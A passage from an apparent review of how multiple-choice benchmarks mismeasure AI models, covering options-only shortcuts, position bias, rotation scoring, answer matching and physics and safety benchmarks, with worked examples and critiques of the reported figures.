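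### Why harder distractors don't reliably help

One remedy is to write more distractors and make them more plausible. MMLU, a widely used set of exam questions in 57 subjects, has four options per item. MMLU-Pro, its harder successor, drops many of the easy questions and has ten options. When shown only the options, most non-reasoning models had lower chance-adjusted scores on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU but still beat random guessing. Two Mistral models did better on MMLU-Pro. Reasoning models had higher chance-adjusted scores on MMLU-Pro than non-reasoning models had on MMLU.

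The harder set, MMLU-Pro, looks even worse if a model can train on it. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. On questions it had not trained on, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro, or 19% and 34% after adjusting for chance. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the extra distractors in MMLU-Pro, and options from the same writer may resemble one another more than they resemble the correct answer. If so, each added distractor is another example of what a wrong answer looks like. The same method scored 51% on MMMU-Pro, a ten-option test with images, without the image or the question.

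Plausible distractors also tend to reveal less about a model's mistakes than they seem to. In the drone question, a model that remembered the reserve might still choose "15 minutes" because it wrongly calculated 14 minutes and took the nearest option, or because it ruled out the other three for bad reasons. The summary of the 2026 conference version of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that the distractor a model picks is often a misleading guide to its actual mistake.

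Two other 2026 benchmarks show how little the pattern of wrong choices reveals about why models err. *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual abstraction, marked one distractor in each item as the likely trap, but models that answered wrongly were no more likely to choose it than the other wrong options. By contrast, on a set of hard finance questions, *FinExam-10K* (2026) found that all the models' wrong answers fell on a single distractor in 148 of 369 items. Models may have given only one wrong answer on some of those items, but a statistical test that allows for this still rules out random choice. Models can choose the same well-designed distractor for different reasons, so a tester has to look at a model's working to learn why it was wrong.

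### When using the options is part of the ability

Models can do well on an options-only test without necessarily using a trick. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, first in full and then with only the options shown. Step-by-step reasoning significantly raised accuracy in 25 of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark when models saw the full question, but in only 15 when they saw just the options. GPT-5 scored 55.7% from the options alone on ARC, a set of school science questions. Longer reasoning helped GPT-5 Mini only slightly.

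Balepur and colleagues then sorted 180 samples of the models' written reasoning by strategy. Some strategies were shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number on the list. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements, looked for what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question and answered it. On ARC, when a model guessed the question, its guess matched the original in 83% of the cases where it reached the right answer and 9% of those where it reached the wrong one.

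A model's written reasoning isn't always a true account of how it reached its answer. In this experiment, the reasoning passed several checks; for example, it mentioned clues that the researchers had planted among the options. Balepur and colleagues still treat it as "soft evidence" and can't rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training.

The researchers also show how to repair an item whose options give away the answer. One question asked what would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. When shown only the options, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine, the correct answer, because it was the only thing that didn't belong in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the bottle.

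Raman and colleagues found that all but one of the reasoning models they tested scored above 80% on PIQA without seeing the goal of the task, compared with 50% for random guessing. A model may do this by recognising that one of the two procedures makes no physical sense. That is a kind of physical common sense, but it is easier than coming up with a good procedure.

Whether a model's reliance on comparing the options is a fault depends on how people will use the model. It isn't a fault in a planner that chooses from a fixed menu of robot skills. But someone who asks how long a drone can hover won't supply four possible answers, so any part of the model's score that came from comparing options doesn't show how well it will answer.

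### Moving the key

Researchers measure position bias, a preference for an option's letter or place in the list, by changing only the order of the options. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and picks A on the rest. It scores 100% if the correct answer is always A and 60% if it is always B. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, it scores 70%, the same as if it guessed at random on the questions it can't solve. Shuffling therefore stops the bias from raising the average score, but whether the model gets one of those questions right still depends on where the correct answer is placed.

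Zeno, Jedidi and Gomez (2025), in *Choosing 'Right' from Wrong*, tested the effect of reordering the options in spatial questions. Each item showed two objects, such as a beer bottle and an armchair, and offered four captions that placed one object on, under, to the left of or to the right of the other. They ran every item in all 24 possible orders, so an unbiased model would choose each letter 25% of the time. InstructBLIP chose A 58% of the time, while one version of LLaVA-1.6 chose it only 5% of the time. Qwen2-VL chose A 52% of the time and D 5% of the time.

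Even the most accurate model, a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Llama 3, was strongly biased against A. It scored 76% overall but chose A only 9% of the time, although A was correct in 25% of the prompts. It can therefore have been right on at most about 36% of those prompts (9 ÷ 25), and must have averaged at least 89% when the correct answer was B, C or D. The labels also mattered. Zeno and colleagues found that Qwen2-VL's accuracy rose from 43% to 54% when they replaced capital letters with lowercase letters or numbers.

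All of these models are small and now old. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, tested newer and much larger ones on MMLU's text questions, placing the correct answer at A in every question, then at B, then C, then D. The table shows the difference in points between each model's scores at its best and worst positions, with extended reasoning modes turned off. "Step by step" means the prompt asked for reasoning before the answer.

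| Model | English, direct answer | English, step by step | Chinese, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 | 19.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.6 | 5.0 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3 235B | 12.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 20.8 |

Li and colleagues' conclusion that larger models have much less position bias broadly holds when models reason step by step in English. With direct answers, however, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-V4 showed more bias than Qwen3 8B. Reasoning made more difference than size, and DeepSeek-V3.2 showed even less bias in its extended reasoning mode. In UAVBench and ERQA-Plus, models must answer with a letter straight away, and position bias tends to be larger when they do.

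Reasoning doesn't always help. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimated position bias in four small models from choices that reveal their attitude to risk. Asking for an explanation before the choice strengthened the bias in all four and reversed its direction in Qwen3 8B. These choices have no correct answer to reason towards, so the order of the options may have more influence. Operating decisions with two equally reasonable actions could have the same problem.

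*Addressing Blind Guessing* found selection bias in models that answer questions about videos as well. In preliminary tests, *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that preferences for particular letters were especially strong when the options looked alike or had similar meanings. Spatial items often have such options, which may differ only in the words "left" and "right".

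An option's wording can also bias a model toward it, wherever it appears in the list. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, found that when they added an option containing a spatial word to a question, models were likely to choose it. They traced this mainly to how the models process language, rather than to a failure to attend to the right part of the image. Shuffling the options can't correct for this bias, because the word moves with its option.

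### Counting an item only if every rotation is right

A stricter scoring rule tests each item in several orders and counts it only if the model is right every time. For the drone question, a tester could use these four rotations:

| Rotation | A | B | C | D | Key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | **12** | 18 | 3 | B |
| 2 | **12** | 18 | 3 | 15 | A |
| 3 | 18 | 3 | 15 | **12** | D |
| 4 | 3 | 15 | **12** | 18 | C |

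A model that always answers A is right in only one of an item's four rotations, so it fails the item. A model that guesses at random each time passes with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%. The model that knows 60% of the answers and otherwise picks A now scores 60% instead of 70%. The LLaVA-1.6 model that scored 76% could pass at most about 36% of its spatial items, because every item includes a rotation with the correct answer at A.

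The rule requires four runs per item, and occasional slips lower the score sharply. A model that is right 95% of the time on every item, with independent errors, would pass only 81% of them (0.95⁴). The score measures consistency as well as knowledge, so it isn't comparable to an ordinary accuracy score. Consistency is worth measuring because a drone's decision shouldn't depend on the order in which software lists the possible actions. Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about medicine in *ReMedQA*, calling a single accuracy score a poor proxy for competence.

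Rotation offers no protection against clues in the content of the options, such as a key that is usually the most cautious action.

### Letting a model match open answers

Removing the options eliminates position bias and clues in the distractors, but it requires grading free-text answers. In answer matching, the tested model sees only the question and writes an answer. A second model gets the question, that answer and the correct answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing. The second model can grade the drone question without knowing how to calculate hover time.

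Chandak and colleagues measured how well different grading methods agree with a trustworthy verdict on each answer. They used Scott's π, which is (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) ÷ (1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the share of answers on which two graders agree and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. If half of all verdicts are "correct", 98.5% agreement gives a π of 0.97, and 63% agreement gives a π of 0.26.

They began with hard competition mathematics, where a program can check the answers. The results for open answers from Qwen2.5-7B were as follows:

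| Method | Agreement with the program (π) |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with the correct one | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the answer with the correct one | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without the correct one | 0.72 |
| The model judges each option separately as true or false | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |

A very small model that had the correct answer was a much better grader than a very large one that didn't. Chance could explain some of the low figure for multiple choice, because the figure compares two separate attempts at a question, and a model that solves a problem only some of the time might succeed with options and fail without them. But in 85% of the disagreements, the model picked the correct option and then gave a wrong open answer, and chance alone wouldn't produce such a lopsided result.

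Science and general-knowledge questions needed human grading, so Chandak and colleagues had two people grade answers from four leading models, with help from web searches and calculators. When recent large models graded the answers, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other, and the small Qwen3-4B came close.

The rankings also changed when models had to write their own answers. OpenAI's GPT models tended to rise, while some open-weight models fell. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, scores fell by more than 20%, and the best model tested reached about 60%.

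In a cost comparison across 17 models, answer matching was no more expensive than multiple choice. The models wrote longer replies when they were given options. They usually tried to solve the problem first, and if their answer wasn't listed, they tried again or checked the options one by one. Their shorter open answers saved roughly as much as the matching model cost, and with a cheaper matching model, the total was lower than for multiple choice.

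The biggest limitation is that many questions can't be answered without their options. For example, "Which of these is closest to the viewer?" doesn't identify what to compare. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that two people judged specific enough and that had a single correct answer. This removed more than half of the items and left a larger share of science and engineering questions. The high agreement figures apply only to questions that meet these criteria.

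Grading a model's written answer by matching it to a single reference answer is a problem for operating decisions, which often have several good answers. If the reference answer is "return to base" and the model writes "land at the nearer site", a matching model will mark it wrong even if the nearer site is safer. Similarly, many routes around a no-fly zone would do, so a program that checks whether a proposed route stays clear of the zone and within the battery limit is a better grader than a comparison with one reference route.

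Chandak and colleagues also did not test whether models could game answer matching, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. For now, they suggest publishing a multiple-choice score alongside the answer-matching score. A model that did well only on answer matching would then arouse suspicion.

### Laboratory safety in both formats

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses both multiple-choice and open questions to test decisions about physical hazards. Experts picked out the main points in laboratory safety manuals, and GPT-4o drafted multiple-choice questions from them and made the distractors harder. At least two experts then checked each text-only question against its source. The researchers also expanded multiple-choice questions into 404 descriptions of realistic laboratory situations and wrote open questions about them. Newer models have since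 overtaken the 19 they tested.

| Task | Items | What the model must do | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, text | 632 | Pick one of four options | 86.6% (GPT-4o) |
| Multiple choice with an image | 133 | Pick one option | 85.0% (GPT-4o) |
| Hazard identification | 1,616 | List the dangers in a situation | 67.9% (GPT-4o-mini) |
| Consequence identification | 1,512 | Predict the results of an unsafe action | 85.9% (DeepSeek-R1) |

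Zhou and colleagues emphasise that no model reached 70% on hazard identification, and they conclude that success on structured questions doesn't carry over to realistic situations. Their results suggest a narrower conclusion, because having to write an answer instead of choosing one can't be the main reason for the low hazard scores. Consequence identification also requires open answers about the same situations, yet its best score is almost the same as the best multiple-choice score.

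Scoring also differs between the two formats, because a multiple-choice item has one correct answer, while an open answer gets credit for the share of the reference points it covers. In one example, students heat ethanol and toluene in open containers on hot plates. The reference answer lists ignition of the vapours, burns from hot containers or spilled solvent, and harm from breathing the vapours. GPT-4o described the fire risk in several ways but left out the other two dangers, so it covered one point of three. A multiple-choice question asking for the main danger would probably have given it full marks. The hazard test thus measures completeness, which matters to someone about to switch on the hot plate and is hard to measure with a single-answer question.

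Scoring a model's list of hazards against reference points favors longer lists, which have more chances to match. GPT-4o-mini came first partly because it wrote more. When Zhou and colleagues told each model to name exactly three, five or ten hazards, GPT-4o and o3-mini overtook it. The score also doesn't fall when a model adds trivial or imaginary hazards, although these could distract a person from the real ones.

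OpenAI's o3-mini graded the open answers. Zhou and colleagues reviewed more than 200 of its grades and found no errors, but o3-mini was also one of the tested models, so it graded its own answers. The situations are described in writing, so, like UAVBench's, they don't test perception.

### Correct choices with faulty reasoning

Another approach keeps the options and grades the reasoning that leads to the choice. FoMER, the collection by Dissanayake and colleagues that includes the supermarket item, contains 1,112 questions of several types, each with a reference chain of reasoning. GPT-4o compares a model's steps with that chain and marks them from 1 to 10 on ten criteria, including physical causality, safety, invented details and missing steps. The reasoning score is the average of these marks and doesn't depend on whether the final answer is right.

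Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL both correctly answered that a video showed someone withdrawing a bolt, so both replies would score the same on accuracy, but their explanations differed substantially. Dissanayake and colleagues use this example to show that a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning.

Final accuracy and reasoning scores can also rank models differently. On the questions from RoboVQA, a set of robot videos, NVIDIA's Cosmos-R1 had the best final accuracy, 85.2%, and a reasoning score of 79.1%. Qwen2.5-VL-32B had the best reasoning score, 83.8%, but a final accuracy of 72.3%. On the multiple-choice questions from BridgeDataV2, which shows a robot arm at work, OpenAI's o4-mini had a reasoning score of 71.5% and a final accuracy of 33.0%.

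A gap that large could mean that o4-mini reasoned well but went wrong at the last step, or that the grader scored plausible text too highly. Dissanayake and colleagues repeated the grading with Qwen3-32B and got very similar averages, but Qwen3-32B can't process images, so it can check whether an explanation resembles the reference but not whether it fits the video. The researchers also had three volunteers grade answers to 50 questions, and their marks were close to GPT-4o's. That supports the grading of final answers more than the grading of reasoning steps.

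Qwen2.5-VL-32B drafted the reference reasoning and people corrected it, so models that reason in a similar style may have an advantage. The reference reasoning also relies on the answer options. In the supermarket item, it rules out one option because the robot already holds the onion and two more because they are labelled "None". A model that copied this elimination would get a good mark for its reasoning, although a robot in a shop wouldn't have a list of options.

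In FoMER, models did worst on multiple-choice questions, better on open ones and best on true-or-false ones. FoMER uses different questions from different datasets for each format, and open answers can earn partial credit, so this result doesn't contradict the gains that Raman and colleagues measured. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to ask the same questions in both multiple-choice and open form.

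## Physics: choosing an answer, deriving one and predicting what happens

"Physics reasoning" can refer to three abilities. The first is solving a stated problem, such as how long a drone can hover on a given battery. The second is judging whether an event on video is possible, such as a ball rolling behind a box and never coming out. The third is acting on objects to get a result, such as throwing a ball so that it lands in a box. Most multiple-choice physics questions, including the aerodynamics items in UAVBench, test only the first ability.

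### The same problems with and without options

PhyX has an open and a multiple-choice version of every problem, so its scores show how the format affects results on the same problems. Shen and colleagues ran 16 models on 1,000 of the problems. The table gives some of the results for problem text that doesn't repeat what the image shows. "Expected" is the score a model would get if it solved the share of problems in the first column and guessed at random among four options on the rest.

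| Model | Open answer | Four options | Expected with options |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 51.2% | 62.9% | 63.4% |
| o4-mini | 45.8% | 86.9% | 59.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.2% | 64.5% | 56.7% |
| InternVL3-78B | 33.1% | 46.9% | 49.8% |
| o3-mini | 31.5% | 76.9% | 48.6% |
| InternVL3-14B | 7.9% | 47.5% | 30.9% |
| Yi-VL-34B | 3.4% | 34.1% | 27.6% |

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini can't take images, so they received captions written by GPT-4o.

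Adding answer options did not bring the 16 models' scores closer together overall. The standard deviation is about 16 points without options and 17 with them. Shen and colleagues conclude that options narrow the gap between strong and weak models, because weak models can rely on surface cues, and some pairs fit this well. The two InternVL3 models are 25 points apart on open answers and less than a point apart with options. But the gap between o4-mini and Yi-VL-34B widens from 42 points to 53 when options are added.

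The answer format changed the models' ranking. DeepSeek-R1 came first on open answers but sixth with options, while o3-mini rose from eighth to second. A developer choosing a model to calculate hover times would pick a different one depending on which scores they used.

Shen and colleagues also tested a version that keeps the image but cuts the text to the bare question. Since the removed text contains only information the image doesn't show, many problems should become impossible to solve. In multiple-choice form, o4-mini fell from 86.9% to 62.6%, but InternVL3-14B fell only from 47.5% to 45.9%. The smaller model can't have been using the removed information much, so its score must have come largely from the options and what it could read in the image.

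### A right letter from a wrong result

A model can also do the physics wrong and still land on the key. The waterfall problem from PhyX, which asks for the water speed in a one-twelfth scale model, offers 0.325, 0.120, 0.491 and 0.212 metres per second. Suppose a model always picks the option closest to its own result:

| How the model scales the speed of 1.70 m/s | Its result | Nearest option | Mark |
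|---|---|---|---|
| Divides by √12 (correct) | 0.491 | 0.491 | Right |
| Divides by the cube root of 12 | 0.743 | 0.491 | Right |
| Leaves the speed unchanged | 1.70 | 0.491 | Right |
| Divides by 12 | 0.142 | 0.120 | Wrong |

The correct answer is the largest option, so any model whose result is above 0.408 gets the point, including one that doesn't scale the speed at all. In the open version, only the result in the first row would be correct.

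Scaria, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Physics Reasoning in Small Language Models*, observed that small models often pick the nearest option. They gave ten models with fewer than 4 billion parameters 1,306 questions from a high-school textbook and had Gemini 2.5 Flash grade the answers and the reasoning separately. Llama 3.2 1B answered 45.7% of the questions correctly, but Scaria and colleagues report fully correct reasoning for only 10.4%. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the best model, the figures are 84.7% and 38.3%. Picking the nearest option can explain only part of these gaps, because the set also contains open questions. Scaria and colleagues also don't report how often the models did this.

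The gaps are probably smaller than reported, because the published figures contradict each other. Scaria and colleagues also give a weighted score, *F* + *P*/2, where *F* is the percentage of replies with fully correct reasoning and *P* is the percentage with partly correct reasoning. For Qwen 3 1.7B, the weighted score is 85.0% and *F* is 38%, so *P* would have to be about 93%. *F* and *P* would then add up to 132% of the questions. The total exceeds 100% for seven of the ten models.

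Dividing the number of fully correct replies by twice the number of questions would produce this error. The true shares would then be about 21% for Llama 3.2 1B and 77% for Qwen 3 1.7B. Qwen's results by question type support this explanation. Its reasoning was fully correct on 88% of the recall-only questions, which make up 18% of the set. An overall figure of 38% would require an average of 27% on the other questions, yet the model reached 36% even on those that Scaria and colleagues class as the most demanding. With the corrected figures, the gap between right answers and fully correct reasoning would still be about 25 points for Llama, but would shrink from 46 points to 8 for Qwen.

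### Questions built from a model's own mistakes

Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *PhysUniBench*, tried to write distractors that a model would be likely to choose. They ran Qwen2.5-VL-72B 16 times on each problem in a large collection of undergraduate problems with diagrams, and discarded those it always solved. The problems it sometimes solved became 2,057 open questions, and those it never solved became 1,247 multiple-choice questions, each with three of the model's wrong answers as distractors.

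On these items, a model that makes Qwen's mistakes will find its result on the list. Qwen itself scored 32.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Other models moved in both directions between the formats:

| Model | Open questions | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 59.7% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5 | 51.6% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 42.7% | 26.9% |
| GPT-4o | 31.2% | 38.2% |

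Comparing these columns doesn't isolate the effect of the format, because the multiple-choice questions are different from the open ones, and harder. The open-answer scores also depend on which model grades them. When Wang and colleagues had two language models grade GPT-5.2's open answers, one accepted 58.0% and the other 65.5%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's low multiple-choice score may not reflect its ability in physics. GPT-5.2 fell from 72.8% on the easiest of five difficulty levels to 44.0% on the hardest, but Gemini stayed between 24% and 30% on all five. If Gemini had been solving some of the problems, it should have solved more of the easy ones. Its open answers did get worse as difficulty increased, so one possible cause is a fault in how the scoring program read its answer letters.

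Selecting the problems that a model never solves also tends to select faulty ones. If a textbook's answer is wrong, a model that calculates correctly will be marked wrong on all 16 attempts, and its correct result may then become a distractor. Human verification of the PhysUniBench problems should have caught some of these errors, but any that remained would be more common in the multiple-choice set than in the original collection.

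### Open-answer physics in 2026

Models have improved greatly since these tests. In an updated results table for *Physics* (2025), a set of university-level problems, GPT-6 Astra scores 90.4% and two other OpenAI models score 90.0% and 89.9%. With 602 test problems, those differences are far too small to rank the three. Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, scores 88.5%, and Qwen3.5-9B, with 9 billion parameters, scores 75.1%.

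The strongest evidence comes from Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*. Physicists contributed 50 research calculations whose answers they had not published. A typical one would take a world expert up to a day. The team added specific values wherever an answer would otherwise have been a formula, so a program could compare numbers that nobody could plausibly guess. Each model worked as an agent, able to write and run programs, once with web search and once without:

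| Agent's model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

In one problem that GPT-6 Astra solved, a fluid flows over a flat plate, a simple stand-in for the surface of a wing. The agent has to find the width of the disturbances that form at a given height above the plate. There is no formula for the answer, so the agent must simulate the flow in three dimensions and measure the result. With web search, Astra failed only one problem, which was to find an equation that would produce a given curve. No other agent solved it either.

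Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once per condition. Astra's score of 49 out of 50 has an exact 95% confidence interval of about 89% to nearly 100%, so the result is impressive even at the lower end. The original answer key was less reliable than Astra. The team first marked several more of Astra's answers wrong, but the experts then found errors in their own solutions and those answers proved correct. A multiple-choice version based on the original solutions might not have included the right answers.

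A model like GPT-6 Astra can derive answers to problems much harder than any in PhyX or UAVBench, so its good physics scores are unlikely to depend on seeing the options. Weaker models' scores may still depend on them, and a drone is more likely to carry a weaker model on board. GLM 5.3, though recent, solved at most about half of the research problems. Two weaker models might score similarly with options but very differently without them, as the InternVL3 models did.

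Astra produced about 18,000 tokens of output per problem and could spend up to eight hours on most of them, while UAVBench allows 16 tokens. Deriving an answer with time and tools doesn't show that a model will derive one when it must immediately reply with a letter.

Even when a model solves a problem, someone else has stated it. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists reach a concrete calculation only after deciding what to ask, and that current agents aren't good at changing direction when a question turns out to be too hard. A drone in difficulty faces a simpler version of this task, because it has to notice a change in the wind before it can calculate anything.

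### What a wrong choice means

Physics teachers have used distractors to study mistakes for decades. In *Force Concept Inventory*, Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer (1992) observe that students arrive with firm beliefs about motion, mostly incompatible with Newton's laws, and that ordinary teaching barely changes them. Their test has 30 questions with five options each. It uses everyday language and what PhysPort calls "common-sense distractors" on its *Force Concept Inventory (FCI)* page for teachers.

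In one question, a boy throws a steel ball straight up, and students choose which forces act on it after it leaves his hand. The answer is gravity alone. Three of the distractors add an upward force that fades as the ball rises. They match a belief that *Exploring the Structure of Misconceptions in the Force Concept Inventory* (2019) describes as "motion implies force". In a university class of 415 students, 38% chose one of these three after a semester of physics. A teacher can reasonably infer from these answers what the students believe and plan a lesson around it.

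That inference depends on evidence about people. A language model might choose the same distractor because it learned the same belief from human writing, or for a reason no student would have.

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?* (2023), ChatGPT scored 18 out of 30 on the Force Concept Inventory (FCI), about the level of a student who has just grasped the basics. West (2023), in *AI and the FCI*, adapted 23 of the questions so that they needed no pictures. ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 answered 15 correctly, and the GPT-4 version answered 22. The GPT-4 version missed only a question about pushing a box against friction. Its answer would have been right if air resistance mattered, and it chose the expected answer once West told it to ignore air resistance.

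West also read the explanations. One question asks what happens to a ball moving in a circle when its string breaks. The ball is heading north at that moment, so it continues north in a straight line. The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT chose a path that curves to the west. A student who made that choice might believe that the ball retains some of its circular motion. ChatGPT's explanation correctly had the ball leaving in a straight line along the tangent, but wrongly had the tangent pointing east and gravity pulling the ball west.

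Right choices could be just as misleading, since five of the 15 came with explanations containing errors no physicist would make. In one explanation, ChatGPT correctly said that a rocket speeds up when its engine pushes sideways, but added that the rocket would move in a circle. A force that always acts at right angles to an object's path can keep it moving in a circle but doesn't change its speed, so the explanation contradicts the answer.

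These questions had circulated for three decades, and models may have seen some of them in training, although West found reasons to doubt it. Tufino, Giovanzana and colleagues (2026), in *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory*, avoided the problem with a new 21-question test on relative motion that had never been online. They asked three models every question 30 times and compared the models' scores with those of 267 first-year physics students. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97%, Gemini 3 Pro 89%, GPT-5.2 73% and the students 62%. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning mode off, and turning it on raised its average to about 85%.

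In one question, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes in a boat, and a drone flies straight across the river. The task is to decide whether the drone is faster relative to Alice than to Roberto. It is, whatever the speeds, because the boat's motion adds to the drone's at right angles from Alice's point of view. If the drone flies at 8 metres per second and the boat moves at 6, the drone's speed relative to Alice is √(8² + 6²), or 10 metres per second. About 84% of the students got this right. GPT-5.2 got it wrong 30 times out of 30, each time answering that it was impossible to tell without knowing the speeds.

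The model had misread the drawing. It described the drone as flying partly in the boat's direction, and its answer would be correct for such a path, since the drone could then be faster or slower relative to Alice. Tufino and colleagues classed all 30 replies as errors of vision with sound physics, so a teacher would be wrong to treat the choice as a sign of a misconception about relative velocity. GPT-5.2's accuracy on this question stayed near zero in its reasoning modes. On two questions where its errors lay in the physics, reasoning raised its accuracy from 60% to 100% and from 43% to over 90%.

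Wording can have the same effect as a misread picture. On another question, GPT-5.2 chose the wrong answer in 97% of runs because the English translation used "comoving", which has a special meaning in relativity. When Tufino and colleagues replaced this with "attached", the model was right 80% of the time.

In their results, GPT-5.2 made errors on 11 of the questions, and its most common wrong choice matched the students' on four of them. With three or four distractors per question, about three matches would be expected by chance. None of the matches was on the six questions it missed most often. The models also repeated the same wrong choice from run to run, while the students' errors were spread over several options.

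An earlier study, *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025), found more similarity between models' mistakes and students'. It tested models from the Llama and Qwen families on 3,202 questions with records of real students' choices. When the models erred, they tended to pick the students' most common wrong answer. The probabilities they gave to the wrong options correlated with the students' choices, though weakly, at 0.28 to 0.37.

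The two findings are compatible if models can fail for different reasons. When a model can't do the physics, it may repeat what people commonly write, including their misconceptions. Models that can do the physics mostly fail by misreading the picture or a word, and the answer they choose then depends on the misreading. As models improve, misreadings should make up more of their errors, and distractors designed for students will explain fewer of them.

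### Judging events on video

Tests of whether a model can tell possible events from impossible ones borrow a method from research on infants, who look longer at events that surprise them. *IntPhys 2* (2025) applies it to computer-generated videos and covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths and don't pass through one another. In an impossible video, a ball might roll behind a screen and come out as a cube.

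A tester can ask a VLM whether the event in a video is possible. But some video models only predict how a video will continue and produce no text. For these, as *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) explains, researchers measure "surprise" from the model's output for each frame. If a model has learned how objects behave, the impossible video should get the higher surprise score. This method avoids answer letters, option wording and parsing failures, but the judgment is still a choice between two outcomes.

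Most models that *IntPhys 2* tested scored about 50%, which is chance level, while people were nearly perfect. A score of 50% alone doesn't show whether a model is guessing or failing to notice any violation of physics. The results date from mid-2025 and may not reflect how current models perform.

More recent evidence suggests that models are still worse at interpreting what they see than at calculating. GPT-6 Astra, which solved nearly all the research problems, fell far short of people on Guo and colleagues' questions about what an image or video implies. Those questions cover much more than impossible events, but they too require a model to work out what is happening from what it sees. In PhysUniBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when Wang and colleagues replaced the diagrams with written captions, so part of its difficulty was in reading the diagrams.

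### Acting on objects

DeepPHY, a 2025 benchmark, has vision-language models play physics puzzles in simulation, including versions of Angry Birds and Cut the Rope. The model looks at the scene and chooses an action, and the simulator then shows what happens. DeepPHY found that even leading models of the time had trouble using physics they could describe to control their actions precisely.

A throw shows why control is harder. Ignoring air resistance, a ball launched at speed *v* and angle *θ* lands at a distance of *v*² × sin(2*θ*) ÷ *g* on level ground, where *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. At 12 metres per second, the lower of the two angles that hit a target 10 metres away is about 21.4 degrees. A model that knows the formula but judges from the picture that the target is 11 metres away calculates 24.2 degrees.

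If a question offers 21, 35, 45 and 80 degrees, the model picks 21, the correct answer. In the game, it throws at 24.2 degrees and the ball lands a metre too far. The wide spacing of the options hides a perception error that determines whether the throw succeeds.

Acting can also be easier than answering a question, because the model can try again. After seeing the ball overshoot, it can lower the angle, and a few throws may be enough even if it doesn't know the formula. A puzzle that allows several throws therefore measures how well a model uses feedback as well as how well it predicts. A tester can separate the two by reporting the success rate on the first throw alongside the rate after several.

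## The same model asked questions and made to act

If one model answers questions well and another flies badly, the cause may be a difference between the models. Researchers can rule that out by giving the same model both kinds of test.

### Correct answers from an agent that never arrived

Garg, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Answering Without Arriving*, ran a software agent through 200 episodes in simulated houses. In each episode, the agent had to find an object that it couldn't see from its starting point. It then answered multiple-choice questions, 800 in total, about what a robot would have seen on a reference route to the object, such as whether the robot saw a sink before a houseplant or how many rooms it entered.

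The agent used Qwen3-VL-4B, a small VLM with 4 billion parameters. Garg and colleagues kept the questions the same and changed only the evidence that the model received:

| Condition | Evidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | The answer options | 39.0% |
| Blind | The question, the options and the name of the target's room | 45.4% |
| Closed loop | Pictures from the agent's own search for the target | 45.5% |
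| Replay | Pictures relevant to each question from a replay of the reference route | 57.4% |

The questions have two, three or four options, which puts the chance level at 33.0%.

In the closed-loop condition, the agent reached none of the 200 targets. Every action it named was valid, but it travelled an average of only about a metre per episode. In one episode from a pilot run, it took eight actions, moved zero metres and answered both questions correctly. One question was whether a toilet was visible in the kitchen, and the correct answer was no.

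With pictures, the model scored 25 points higher than in the blind run on whether an object had gone out of view, but 17 points lower on whether an object was present and 19 points lower on which room an object was in. These differences happened to cancel out, so the near tie between 45.5% and 45.4% doesn't mean that the model ignored its pictures. The blind prompt also named the target's room, which the closed-loop prompt did not, and this may explain some of the losses.

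### Three faults in the questions

Garg and colleagues audited their own benchmark and found that the model could answer many questions from the text alone. The problem affected four of the eight question types, which contain 397 of the 800 questions. On questions about the order in which the robot saw two things, the model scored 60.3% when given only the answer options.

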